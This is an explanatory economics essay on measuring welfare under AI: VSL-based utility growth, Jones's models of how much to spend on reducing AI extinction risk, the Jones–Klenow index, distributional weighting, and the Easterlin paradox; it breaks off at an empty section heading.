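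Economists can avoid an infinite answer by measuring backwards, asking how little money a person could have today and still be as well off as somebody in 1800. The answer is finite as long as the things people bought then are still on sale. This could help compare life before AI with life after it. But a world with AI and a world without it would have different goods and prices, so this method wouldn't provide one scale for comparing them. Trammell and Jones propose replacing real GDP as a measure of living standards with what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying.

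## Can the value people put on staying alive track living standards?

People have to be alive to enjoy anything, so what they will pay to stay alive should depend on everything that makes life worth living, including new inventions, free services and clean air. Trammell and Jones therefore start from the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, divided by the size of that reduction.

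### What dangerous jobs pay

Economists often estimate the VSL from wages. In an example from Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job in which one more worker in 10,000 dies. Ten thousand such workers together receive $10 million for one more expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. This figure describes only how workers trade money against a small risk, not a sum for which any of them has agreed to die.

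Real jobs differ in many other ways, so economists compare wages across many occupations and try to adjust for differences such as education and experience. Their results vary a lot. *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (Solum, 2026) reports new estimates by W. Kip Viscusi that put a year of life at $600,000 to $800,000, while *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses about $250,000. Part of the gap arises because Jones divides $10 million equally among 40 years. Giving later years less weight, by discounting them at Viscusi's rate of 3%, would raise Jones's figure to about $430,000.

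*The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life* (Payson, Dwyer and Payson, 2026) objects that taking the median of such different studies creates an illusion of consensus. This matters less for tracking living standards than for setting safety rules, because the growth rate would still be right if every estimate were twice as high as it should be. But if the error changed over time, the growth rate would be wrong.

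### From the VSL to living standards

Suppose we could measure how good the rest of a woman's life will be for her, on a scale where death is zero. Economists call this her lifetime utility. Say it is 1,000 units, and an extra dollar would add 0.0001 units. Cutting her risk of death by one in 10,000 gains her 0.1 units, which is worth $1,000 to her. Her VSL is therefore $10 million, or 1,000 divided by 0.0001. In general,

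VSL = lifetime utility / value of an extra dollar

The VSL can therefore rise because life has become better or because an extra dollar is worth less to people, as is usually the case when they get richer. Trammell and Jones use people's saving to separate the two effects.

Suppose the interest rate is 5%, and people discount the future by 1% a year, meaning that they count a benefit next year as worth 1% less than the same benefit now. Someone who saves $100 gets $105 next year. If a dollar were going to be just as useful to her then, she would gain by saving more. She stops when the $105, after discounting, is worth the same to her as $100 now, so a dollar must be worth about 4% less to her next year. The value of an extra dollar therefore grows at the discount rate minus the interest rate, which here is −4%. Putting this together with the VSL gives

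growth in lifetime utility = growth in VSL + discount rate − interest rate

For the United States between 1940 and 2024, Trammell and Jones put VSL growth at 6.0% a year, the discount rate at 1% and the interest rate at 4.7%. Lifetime utility therefore grew by 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3% a year, which made it about seven times as high in 2024 as in 1940.

These figures are nominal, so the calculation needs no price index. Three percentage points of extra inflation would add three points to both VSL growth and the interest rate, and the increases would cancel out. The formula also doesn't use spending shares, so it avoids the problem that slowed real GDP growth after the invention of string quartets.

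### A sevenfold rise, a doubling or a fall?

The sevenfold figure combines two sources. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn applied the same method to census data to estimate the VSL of young American men in 1940, 1950, 1960, 1970 and 1980. For 2024, Trammell and Jones use the US Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million. When they instead assume the VSL grew in line with income, lifetime utility rises fivefold.

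Standard methods give only about a doubling. They assume a fixed relation between real consumption and utility, in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. In one version, utility is the logarithm of annual consumption in thousands of dollars. Going from $10,000 to $20,000 a year then raises utility by 30%, and going from $20,000 to $40,000 raises it by another 23%.

A fixed relation leaves out things that nobody could buy before. Nathan Rothschild, then the richest man in the world, died in 1836 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. If people's willingness to pay for safety has grown much faster than their consumption can explain, new and better goods may be the reason.

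The rise was very uneven, though. Trammell and Jones's slides from March 2026 give these annual rates, all with a discount rate of 1%:

| | VSL growth (%) | Interest rate (%) | Growth in lifetime utility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | 4.9 | −0.5 |

On these figures, lifetime utility rose almost ninefold by 1980 and then fell by about a fifth. It is hard to believe that Americans' lives became almost three times as good in the 1940s, improved by only about 12% in the 1950s, and got worse after 1980, during the decades that brought the internet and much better treatment for heart disease. Errors in the VSL estimates are a more likely explanation.

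The fall after 1980 depends on comparing Costa and Kahn's figure for young men with a government figure for everybody. Trammell, in *Utility Growth and the VSL*, worries that this comparison tells us little, because VSL estimates vary so much by method. The fall would disappear if the right figure for 2024 were about $17 million. That is quite possible, since Viscusi's values for a year of life imply a VSL of roughly $14 million to $18 million for someone with 40 years left to live.

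The choice of interest rate matters even more. Trammell and Jones add one percentage point to the rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. People accept a low return on these because they are safe and easy to sell, so the rate understates what people need to be paid to postpone spending. But nobody knows exactly how much to add. The table uses the version in which the VSL grows in line with income:

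| Interest rate | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| 1 point higher | 5.1 |
| 2 points higher | 2.2 |
| 3 points higher | 1.0 |
| 4 points higher | 0.4 |

The abstract of the full paper confirms both the rise of more than fivefold and the fall of more than half if the true rate is four points above Treasury bills. Adding four points is not absurd, since it would put the average rate since 1940 at about 7.7%, and many people pay more than that to borrow. The main calculation also assumes that savers can buy annuities, which pay a higher return because the seller keeps the money when the saver dies. Without annuities, the rise since 1940 would be larger, at 13-fold to 17-fold.

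Trammell and Jones call their calculation "just suggestive", according to Faster, Please!, and that seems right, because an error of one percentage point a year in any of the three inputs changes the answer by a factor of 2.3 over 84 years. In principle, the formula is a good way to include new goods, but the current data can't show whether lifetime utility rose sevenfold or hardly at all.

### Other reasons the VSL might rise

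The VSL may have grown more slowly than Costa and Kahn found. They argue that their trend is a lower bound, partly because earlier estimates are more likely to include extra pay for the risk of injury. But Viscusi and Joseph Aldy argued in 2003 that when real consumption rises by 1%, the real VSL rises by only 0.5% to 0.6%. If consumption grows by 2% a year, using 0.5% instead of 1% lowers annual growth in utility by one percentage point. That would shrink the fivefold rise to about a doubling, which is what the standard methods give. Trammell found that a gap remained even with the lower figure, but he used the Treasury bill rate with nothing added, and his calculation ended in 1980.

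People also have to know how dangerous their jobs are. Suppose a mine kills two workers in 10,000 each year, but the miners believe it kills one and want an extra $500 a year for the risk. An economist who uses the true death rate would calculate a VSL of $2.5 million. If the miners then learn the truth and ask for $1,000, the VSL doubles to $5 million although their lives are no better.

Attitudes to death may change as well. The VSL depends on how much better people think it is to be alive than dead. Someone who stops believing in heaven, or who comes to feel that her family needs her, may pay more to stay alive even if she enjoys life no more than before.

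Finally, interest rates reflect what savers expected, not what happened. Americans who remembered the Great Depression may have saved in case it came back, even at low interest rates. If they then grew rich instead, an extra dollar lost value to them faster than those rates implied, and the formula overstates how much their lives improved. Trammell tested how much this could matter by replacing actual interest rates with 7% a year and assuming no discounting. Utility still rose by 61% between 1940 and 1980, compared with 46% by the standard method. Unexpected growth is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, at least if Costa and Kahn's figures are right. Trammell thinks each of these explanations may account for part of the gap, along with a real improvement in people's lives.

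### What would happen to the formula under AI?

AI could raise interest rates before it raises the measured VSL. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, while companies want to borrow more to build data centres. Suppose the VSL is growing by 4% a year, and the discount rate is 1%. If the interest rate goes from 4% to 9%, the calculation changes as follows:

| | VSL growth | Discount rate | Interest rate | Growth in lifetime utility |
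|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4% | 1% | 4% | +1% |
| After | 4% | 1% | 9% | −4% |

After five years at the higher rate, lifetime utility would appear to have fallen by 18%, even if nobody's life had got worse.

In theory this shouldn't happen. Lifetime utility includes the future, so the VSL should jump as soon as people expect AI to improve their lives. But wage studies take years, so economists might detect the jump late. If a new study then found that the VSL was 50% higher than they had thought, the 18% fall would turn into a 23% rise. Anyone who uses this formula to judge AI should therefore wait for new VSL estimates rather than extend the old trend while updating interest rates every month.

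The people whose wages determine the VSL may also differ from the people whose saving determines interest rates. If investors expect AI to make them rich, interest rates will rise, but a roofer with no savings and a stagnant wage needs an extra dollar as much as ever. Combining his VSL with the investors' interest rate would show a fall in utility that he hasn't experienced.

New goods can cause an error too. Suppose AI leads to unexpected new goods that raise the woman's lifetime utility from 1,000 units to 1,200. Because she has better things to buy, an extra dollar now adds 0.00015 units instead of 0.0001. Her VSL falls from $10 million to $8 million, although she is 20% better off. Interest rates from before the invention would not reflect the jump in the value of a dollar, so the formula would show a 20% loss. Trammell argues that good and bad surprises should balance out on average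 if people's expectations aren't biased. That is somewhat reassuring over many decades, but transformative AI could be one very large surprise.

Wages may also provide less evidence. If robots take over mining, roofing and other dangerous work, economists will have to rely more on other choices, such as what people pay for safer cars.

### Putting a price on danger from AI

The VSL is easier to use for pricing a known danger. At $13.7 million, one extra death per 1,000 people a year costs each person $13,700 a year (0.001 × $13.7 million). If AI added this risk while raising each person's consumption by $10,000 a year, GDP would probably go up, but people would be $3,700 a year worse off on average. By the same calculation, an AI system that prevented that many deaths would be worth $13,700 a year to each person, though somewhat less if most of the people it saved were very old.

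If workers know about the danger and expect it to shorten their lives, their lifetime utility is already lower, so subtracting the $13,700 from a measure based on the VSL would count the same harm twice. If they don't know about it, the $13,700 does have to be subtracted.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this reasoning to the possibility that AI kills everyone. With a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones notes that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a death rate of roughly 0.3%, although he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

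How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and safety work could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that maximum reduction. He finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. The first dollar buys safety worth roughly $3, and each further dollar buys less.

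Nobody knows the true values of these inputs, so Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, for example, the first dollar would buy only about 30 cents' worth of safety. Jones makes a strong case that a 1% risk would justify far more than token spending if we knew how to reduce it, but his calculation can't establish that the risk is that large.

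The VSL describes small risks, and multiplying it by a large risk can give absurd answers. With a VSL of $13.7 million, a 10% risk of death would cost each person $1.37 million, which most people could never pay. To value large risks, economists need to know how much people gain from being richer.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones imagines an AI system that raises consumption by 10% for each year people use it but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption, so the 1% risk is as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and the 10% gain outweighs it. At a 2% risk, the equivalent loss is 12%, so it is best to stop using the system at once.

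Even with the 1% risk, people should eventually stop, because life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as they get richer. When they should stop depends on how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable as consumption rises. If doubling someone's consumption makes an extra dollar worth half as much, they should continue for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If it makes an extra dollar worth only a quarter as much, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction.

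Jones then considers a single gamble. AI either kills everyone immediately or makes life better permanently. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the largest risk of extinction worth taking:

| Value of an extra dollar when consumption doubles | Growth rises to 10% | Consumption becomes infinite | Growth rises to 10% and the death rate halves |
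|---|---|---|---|
| About a half | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| A quarter | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| An eighth | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite consumption is worth little risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much anyone can gain from consuming more. The gain from living longer has no such limit, so people who would refuse a 5% risk for faster growth might accept more than 25% if AI would also let them live to 200 instead of 100.

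The limit on what consumption can add is the weakest part of this argument, and Jones's later work with Trammell gives a reason to question it. If new goods raise that limit, as the sevenfold rise since 1940 may suggest, a future with many AI inventions could justify more risk than the lower rows imply. There is less reason to expect new goods to raise the limit if lifetime utility has hardly risen since 1940. So the uncertainty about interest rates also affects how much AI risk people should accept.

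Jones (2011) argued in *Life and Growth* that the value of life can rise faster than consumption, so a rich society may choose safety over further growth. In the middle row of the table, doubling consumption would raise the value of a year of life from 6 to 13 times consumption. Trammell is less confident that this will continue, because people may not want to give up money for safety when they have exciting new things to buy.

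Poorer people have more to gain from extra consumption, so they should be willing to take bigger risks to get it. A single national VSL hides this difference. Poorer people accept less money for the same danger, perhaps just because they need the money more, and this doesn't mean their lives matter less.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Many people disagree, since extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. The extra pay people accept for dangerous jobs doesn't measure what those generations are worth. When Jones adds the welfare of one future generation as large as the present one, the best level of spending on AI safety in his main case rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

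## How can health, free time and inequality be counted with consumption?

The value of a statistical life can't reliably track living standards by itself, but economists can use it to put health on the same scale as consumption. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) does this in an index that combines consumption, life expectancy, free time and inequality. Historians later applied the index to English workers.

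The index measures consumption-equivalent welfare, which expresses a difference in welfare as the proportional change in consumption that would be worth as much. It compares countries from the position of a hypothetical person who will live as a random member of a society, without knowing whether she will be rich or poor, work long hours or short ones, or die young. She would be indifferent between living in the United States and living in France if everyone's consumption in the United States were multiplied by 0.92, so French welfare is 92% of the American level.

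The idea of choosing from behind a "veil of ignorance" comes from the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi. Rawls thought people behind the veil would care most about the worst-off. Jones and Klenow instead give every life equal weight.

### France and the United States

In 2005, French GDP per person was only 67% of the American figure. The table adds the other items one at a time:

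| | France | United States | French level after including this (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (US = 100) | 67 | 100 | 67 |
| Consumption as a share of GDP | 79% | 90% | 58 |
| Life expectancy | 80.1 years | 77.4 years | 67 |
| Hours worked per person a year | 535 | 877 | 73 |
| Inequality of consumption | 0.42 | 0.54 | 81 |
| Inequality of hours (standard deviation) | 747 | 1,091 | 92 |

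Jones and Klenow average hours worked over everyone, including children and pensioners, and measure consumption inequality as the standard deviation of log consumption. Inequality in hours matters because they assume that the burden of work rises with the square of hours worked. Two people who each work 1,000 hours therefore bear half the total burden they would if one worked 2,000 hours and the other none.

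Across the 13 countries with detailed data, the index and GDP per person have a correlation of 0.98, because rich countries are so much richer than poor ones. But the two measures typically differ by about 35%. In a larger, rougher comparison for 2007, Singapore is an extreme case, with GDP per person at 117% of the American level and welfare at only 57%, mostly because it invested so much of its output. A country that spends heavily on AI data centres could show a similar gap until the data centres start to raise what its people consume.

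### An invented AI decade

Jones and Klenow also give a simpler formula for countries without detailed surveys. It can compare two dates as well as two countries:

log(welfare ratio) = u × (e₁ − e₀)/e₀ + log(c₁/c₀) + v(h₁) − v(h₀) − ½(σ₁² − σ₀²)

The subscripts 0 and 1 stand for the start and the end. Life expectancy is e, average consumption is c, hours worked per person are h, and σ is the inequality of consumption. The burden of work is v(h) = −7.1 × (h/5,840)², where 5,840 is the number of waking hours in a year. The value of an extra year of life is

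u = 5 + log(c₁) + v(h₁) − ½σ₁²

with consumption measured relative to the American average in 2007. The 5 comes from assuming that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American was worth $6 million.

Suppose that a country starts at that level of consumption and has the following decade:

| | Start | End | Contribution (logs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 1.00 | 1.20 | +0.182 |
| Life expectancy | 78 | 80 | +0.125 |
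| Hours worked per person | 880 | 790 | +0.031 |
| Inequality of consumption | 0.54 | 0.62 | −0.046 |
| Total | | | +0.292 |

A total of 0.292 in logs means that welfare has risen by 34%, while consumption has risen by only 20%. Without the extra two years of life, welfare would have risen by 18%, slightly less than consumption.

The result therefore depends heavily on u, the value of an extra year of life measured in years of consumption, which is about 4.9 here. If u were half as large, welfare would have risen by 26%, and if it were twice as large, by 52%. Estimates of the VSL vary enough that either figure is possible.

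The size of the inequality penalty also depends on an assumption. The formula treats an extra dollar as worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. If it were worth a quarter as much, the loss from wider inequality would double, from about 4.5% to about 9%. The penalty is the same whether people take turns being poor or the same people stay poor all their lives, because someone choosing from behind the veil faces the same odds in any given year. Many people would think it much worse for AI to create a permanent underclass than for people to take turns being poor.

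Very large changes cause a further problem, because the value of an extra year of life depends on how rich the person living it is. Jones and Klenow find that American welfare is 106 times Malawi's if they value Malawi's shorter lives at Malawi's level of consumption, and 796 times if they value them at the American level. If AI made people a hundred times richer, economists would likewise have to choose whether to value longer lives at the old level of consumption or the new one.

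Any error in measuring real consumption also becomes an error in the index. If statisticians had overstated inflation by one percentage point a year during the invented decade, the true rise in welfare would be 48% instead of 34%. Free AI services would also make the index understate welfare, because they add nothing to measured consumption. Jones and Klenow also leave out illness, crime, political freedom and the natural environment.

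### Lost jobs count as free time

The index's most serious flaw for judging AI is that it treats all time outside paid work as leisure or useful work at home. In the invented decade, hours worked per person fell by about 10%. The simple formula adds 0.031 for this whether everybody started taking Friday afternoons off or one worker in ten lost their job to AI.

The detailed version does distinguish them, because it includes inequality of hours. Suppose half the population works 1,760 hours a year, the other half doesn't work, and consumption stays the same. If every worker's hours fall by 10%, welfare rises by 6.5%. If a tenth of the workers lose their jobs and the rest work as before, welfare rises by 3.4%. So mass layoffs still count as an improvement, though a smaller one than shorter hours for every worker.

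Even more strangely, these numbers imply that a woman who works 1,760 hours a year could lose her job and almost half of her consumption without being any worse off. Jones and Klenow set the burden of work by assuming that the average worker chooses her own hours and stops when another hour's pay is no longer worth the effort. That assumption fails for someone whose employer has replaced her with software, because she did not choose to work zero hours. Surveys also suggest that unemployment greatly reduces well-being, beyond the effect of the lost income.

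A simple fix would be to count time as leisure only if people don't want more paid work. Labour surveys already include this question. This change would remove the false gain, but the index would still leave out the harm of being out of work.

### What longer life has been worth

If AI greatly improves medicine, its largest benefit may be longer lives, which were also the largest gain in some earlier periods. *The Health of Nations* (Nordhaus 2002) estimates what longer life was worth to Americans between 1900 and 1995. It finds that the annual death rate, adjusted for changes in the population's age, fell by 2,249 per million people between 1975 and 1995. At $2.66 million for each death prevented, this was worth about $5,980 per person a year. Average consumption was $14,700, so the gain was about 40% of consumption over twenty years, or 2% a year, the same rate at which consumption itself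 grew.

Over the whole period, longer life was worth an extra 2.2% to 3.0% of consumption each year, while consumption itself grew by about 2.1% a year. Nordhaus concluded that longer life had added roughly as much as all other gains in consumption combined. Jones and Klenow's later estimates for several countries suggest that the gains from longer life were closer to half as large.

To check this result against intuition, Nordhaus informally asked people whether they would rather have the health conditions of 1948 with the other goods of 1998, or the health conditions of 1998 with the other goods of 1948. Most people either chose the health conditions of 1998 or found the decision very hard, and older people almost always chose the health conditions of 1998. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that the result isn't absurd. The most fragile part of his calculation is the value of preventing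 a death. He assumed that it had always been the same multiple of consumption, but suspected that the multiple had risen.

*The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2006) estimates that gains in life expectancy over the twentieth century were worth more than $1.2 million to each American alive in 2000. Gains between 1970 and 2000 added about $3.2 trillion a year to national wealth, about half of GDP, and half of this came from progress against heart disease. The paper also estimates that permanently cutting cancer deaths by 1% would be worth almost $500 billion to present and future Americans, and a cure about $50 trillion.

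Murphy and Topel also found that each of these gains makes the others more valuable. Someone who no longer expects to die of a heart attack at 65 has more to gain from a cancer drug that would help her at 75. Progress since 1970 had raised the value of further progress by about 18%. Higher incomes raise it too, so an AI system that discovers drugs would be worth more in a world that AI had already made richer. None of these figures subtracts the cost of care. They found that the gains since 1970 greatly exceeded the extra spending overall, but not for some groups, especially elderly women.

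### Whose gains count for how much?

Measures based on willingness to pay usually add up dollars, which gives rich people more weight. If a rich father would pay $1,000 for an AI tutor and a poor father would pay $100, the richer child's lessons count ten times as much in the total, even if both children learn the same amount.

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks defended adding up dollars in this way. They argued that a change makes the economy more efficient if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Whether to pay the compensation was, in their view, a separate political question. Suppose that AI raises an investor's income from $1 million to $1.1 million and cuts the pay of ten clerks from $40,000 to $35,000 each. The investor gains $100,000 and the clerks lose $50,000 in total, so the change passes their test. But if the investor keeps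 the money, ten people are worse off and one is better off.

One alternative is to give more weight to a dollar that goes to a poorer person. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, the investor's $100,000 counts for about as much as $4,000 going to the clerks. The clerks' losses count for more than $50,000, so the change has made people worse off overall.

The best reason to give more weight to poorer people's gains is that $5,000 matters far more to a clerk than to a millionaire. Weighting all gains equally also requires an assumption, that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. Jones and Klenow's index already includes a form of this weighting, because it treats people as willing to give up some average consumption to avoid the risk of being poor.

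One objection to weights is that nobody knows the right ones. If an extra dollar is worth a quarter as much when income doubles, the investor's dollar counts for 1/625 of a clerk's instead of 1/25. Some people also think it matters how the investor earned the money, which a formula based only on income can't take into account. Weights can also favour wasteful policies. At a weight of 25, taking $100 from a millionaire to give a clerk $5 would count as an improvement, although a well-run tax system could give her much more of the $100. Many economists therefore prefer to maximise total income and redistribute it through taxes.

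That last argument is about choosing policies, and it is much weaker for judging what has already happened. If the government taxed the investor to compensate the clerks, their after-tax incomes already reflect that. Compensation the government could have paid but didn't does not help the clerks. A fair verdict on AI should therefore use people's actual incomes after taxes and benefits, and show how the result changes with different weights, including no weights at all.

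### Different prices for rich and poor

Price indices also give more weight to the rich. Suppose a poor household spends $20,000 a year and its prices rise by 5%, while a rich household spends $180,000 and its prices rise by 1%. An index weighted by spending shows inflation of 1.4%, but the average of the two households' rates is 3%.

Jaravel and Lashkari found that inflation has been higher for poor American households than for rich ones since the 1950s. In *The Unequal Gains from Product Innovations*, Jaravel (2018) used American shopping data from 2004 to 2015 to compare the poorest and richest fifths of households. Prices in shops rose 0.66 percentage points a year faster for the poorest fifth. Including the benefit of new products widened the gap to 0.88 points. For everything households buy, including housing and health care, the gap was 0.37 points a year, or about 4% over the eleven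 years.

Jaravel's explanation is that companies design new products for the customers whose spending is growing fastest, and in this period those were richer households. Competition from new products lowers the prices of existing ones in the same part of the market. For example, organic spinach cost 60% more than ordinary spinach in 2004 but only 7% more in 2015. To check that demand was the cause, he used changes in the size of age, education and regional groups, which buy different things. When demand for a type of product grew one percentage point faster, inflation for existing products of that type was 0.42 percentage points lower. He calculated that this process could explain more than half of the gap.

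Cheaper organic food hurt some poor families by lowering the official food price index, which the government uses to decide how much to raise food stamp benefits. Most people on food stamps don't buy organic food.

AI could widen this gap if companies compete hardest to sell tools to lawyers and programmers. But new products often start as luxuries and then spread to everyone, as cars did, and copying software costs very little. To find out which effect is stronger, statistical agencies would need to publish price indices by income group that include AI services.

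### Who is gaining from AI so far?

In the United States, richer people use AI more and more often report benefiting from it. Bailey (2026), in *Who Benefits From AI?*, reports Census Bureau figures showing that 77% of adults in households earning $150,000 or more had used AI in the previous two months, compared with 42% of those in households earning under $25,000. Among users, 53% of the richer group and 30% of the poorer group said AI made them more productive. The bureau collected these answers in June 2025, so they are rather old, and people may misjudge their own productivity.

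Workplace experiments suggest that AI helps weaker workers most. Leigh (2026), in *AI Lets Novices Catch Up While the Biggest Gains Flow to Capital*, cites a study of more than 5,000 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average and by about 30% for less experienced and skilled agents. In another experiment, AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between more and less educated workers. These results are consistent with the survey, because AI can help novices more than experts within the same job while helping well-paid occupations more than badly paid ones. Higher productivity doesn't guarantee higher pay, as English workers found during Engels' pause.

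Leigh expects the largest gains to go to owners of capital. Share prices already provide some evidence of this. In January, Fortune (2026) reported an Oxford Economics estimate that AI had raised American household wealth by more than 7%, with most of the gain going to people on high incomes. The top fifth of earners hold 87% of directly owned shares and mutual funds, according to a September article in Fortune (2026). Jones and Klenow's index would not include these gains until people spent them, which is reasonable because share prices can fall.

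Differences between countries are larger. In most of Sub-Saharan Africa, fewer than one in ten people of working age use AI, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to study who benefits from AI in more than 100 countries. It measured how concentrated Claude's use was in well-paid occupations. A score of 0 means that use is neutral between high-paid and low-paid work, and a score near 1 means that almost all of it is in the highest-paid work. The United States scored 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Professionals make up less than 5% of Tanzania's workers, so most people there get little direct benefit. But concentration fell in 53 of 110 countries between November 2025 and February 2026.

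Fan and Nguyen also estimated that AI was saving time worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP in the 86 countries with suitable data. The total ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion under other assumptions about Claude's market share. They valued each hour at local wages, so an hour saved for someone earning $40 counts twenty times as much as an hour saved for someone earning $2. This is a sensible way to measure labour costs, but like other dollar totals, it gives the rich more weight. The data exclude China and come from one company's consumer service.

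Poor countries also have less to lose in some ways. The share of jobs that generative AI could automate is over three times as high in rich countries as in poorer ones, according to the World Bank report described in Roy's *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality*. The danger is greater for countries such as India and the Philippines, which earn a lot by selling services abroad. Leigh warns that cheap AI could undercut that business. If it did, customers in rich countries would gain from lower prices while workers in Manila lost their jobs, and each country's national statistics would show only one of these effects.

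### One number or thirty-one?

The best-known index of this kind, the United Nations' Human Development Index, combines income, life expectancy and education. It puts each on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives them equal weight, but the values chosen for 0 and 1 affect how much each item counts. If life expectancy runs from 20 to 85 years and income from $100 to $75,000 on a log scale, an extra year of life counts as much as 11% more income in a simple average. In the invented AI decade, Jones and Klenow's formula makes it worth about 6% more consumption. Their figure is also uncertain, but it is based on evidence about what people will pay to stay alive.

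A dashboard avoids weights by reporting each item separately. The United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026) is the work of an expert group led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig, which proposed 31 indicators:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Peace, human rights and the planet | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness, life satisfaction |
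| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Poverty, income inequality, wealth share of the richest 1% |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, natural resources, young people not working or studying |

The experts write that judging AI by its contribution to GDP alone would be "myopic", because AI could make productivity grow much faster and also bring mass unemployment or new weapons. Their dashboard would catch some harms that Jones and Klenow's index misses. It includes a measure of people who want more work than they have, so layoffs would count as a loss instead of a gain in leisure. But none of the 31 indicators measures what people gain from free digital services. Several also arrive two to four years late, a long time when AI is changing quickly.

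A dashboard also can't show whether people are better off overall when some indicators improve and others worsen, as the experts acknowledge. In the invented decade, income and life expectancy improved while inequality got worse, so people who like AI and people who dislike it could each cite figures that support their view. The experts recommended developing a few headline indices to go with the dashboard, but could not agree on which ones. One option they discussed would adjust household income for inequality. Another would also lower the income figure when health, the environment or other parts of life fell short of a benchmark.

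Dashboards and indices work better together. If every indicator improves, we can say that people are better off without choosing weights. If some improve and others worsen, an index can show what the conclusion depends on. Suppose that consumption rises by 20% but life expectancy falls from 78 to 75, and nothing else changes. By Jones and Klenow's formula, the two changes cancel out if a year of life is worth about 4.7 years' consumption. Their own figure is 4.9, so the index shows a very small loss. Someone who thinks that a year of life is worth only three years' consumption would conclude that people were better off.

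## Can we ask people how well their lives are going?

Jones and Klenow's index needs a figure for the value of an extra year of life, and a dashboard leaves its readers to weigh the indicators for themselves. Researchers can avoid both problems by asking people to judge their own lives as a whole. Economists call the answers subjective well-being, meaning people's own reports of how satisfied or happy they are. The main questions are:

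| Subject | What researchers ask |
|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | How satisfied people are with their lives nowadays, from 0 to 10 |
| The ladder | Which step they stand on, if 0 is the worst possible life for them and 10 is the best |
| Mood | How happy, sad or stressed they felt, often for each part of the previous day |
| Purpose | Whether their lives have meaning and direction |

These questions are attractive for judging AI because they don't require prices or a list of goods. If a man has gained a free chatbot and a better heart drug but lost his job, his answer should reflect all three. The questions are also cheap to ask. The United Nations experts put life satisfaction on their dashboard. But it is hard to know what an answer of 7 means, and whether it will mean the same thing in twenty years.

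### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer Americans were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become steadily happier as the country grew richer. According to *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026), the modern version is that richer people and countries report higher satisfaction at any one time, but over the long run, countries whose economies grow faster do not become happier any faster.

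*Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (Prati and Senik, 2026) combines surveys that used the ladder question into the longest American series. The average answer was 6.58 in 1959 and 6.67 in 2005. It jumped to 7.18 in 2006, but the data also switch to a different survey that year. GDP per person almost tripled between 1959 and 2008. In March 2026, American workers rated their satisfaction with life at 6.9 on average, though that figure comes from a different question and excludes people without jobs.

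O'Connor reports estimates from up to 123 countries. Even the largest implies that an extra percentage point of growth every year would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. If AI added five percentage points to annual growth for twenty years, incomes would be about 2.6 times as high as otherwise, and by this estimate average happiness would be one point higher. No rich country has grown that fast, so this is only a rough guide.

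Other economists doubt that the paradox exists. Stevenson and Wolfers (2008), in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being*, found a clear link between GDP per person and well-being across countries, and no income level above which the link disappeared. They also found that happiness tended to rise within countries as their economies grew.

In *The Easterlin Paradox*, Easterlin and O'Connor (2025) reply that critics use comparisons between countries, or short-term ups and downs, to answer a question about long-term trends. Happiness falls in a recession and recovers with the economy, so data that start in a slump will show both rising together. Surveys in many formerly communist countries have the same problem because they began just after the economies had collapsed. O'Connor therefore wants at least ten years of data, and preferably a full business cycle.

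That reply doesn't settle the matter. In *Economic Growth and Happiness in Nations Between 1946-2019*, Kamilcelebi and Veenhoven used 118 series from 48 countries, each covering at least twenty years, and still found a considerable correlation between growth and changes in happiness. I think the safest conclusion is that growth may raise reported happiness over the long run, but by much less than the happiness gap between rich and poor countries suggests.

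### Why might the answers stay flat?

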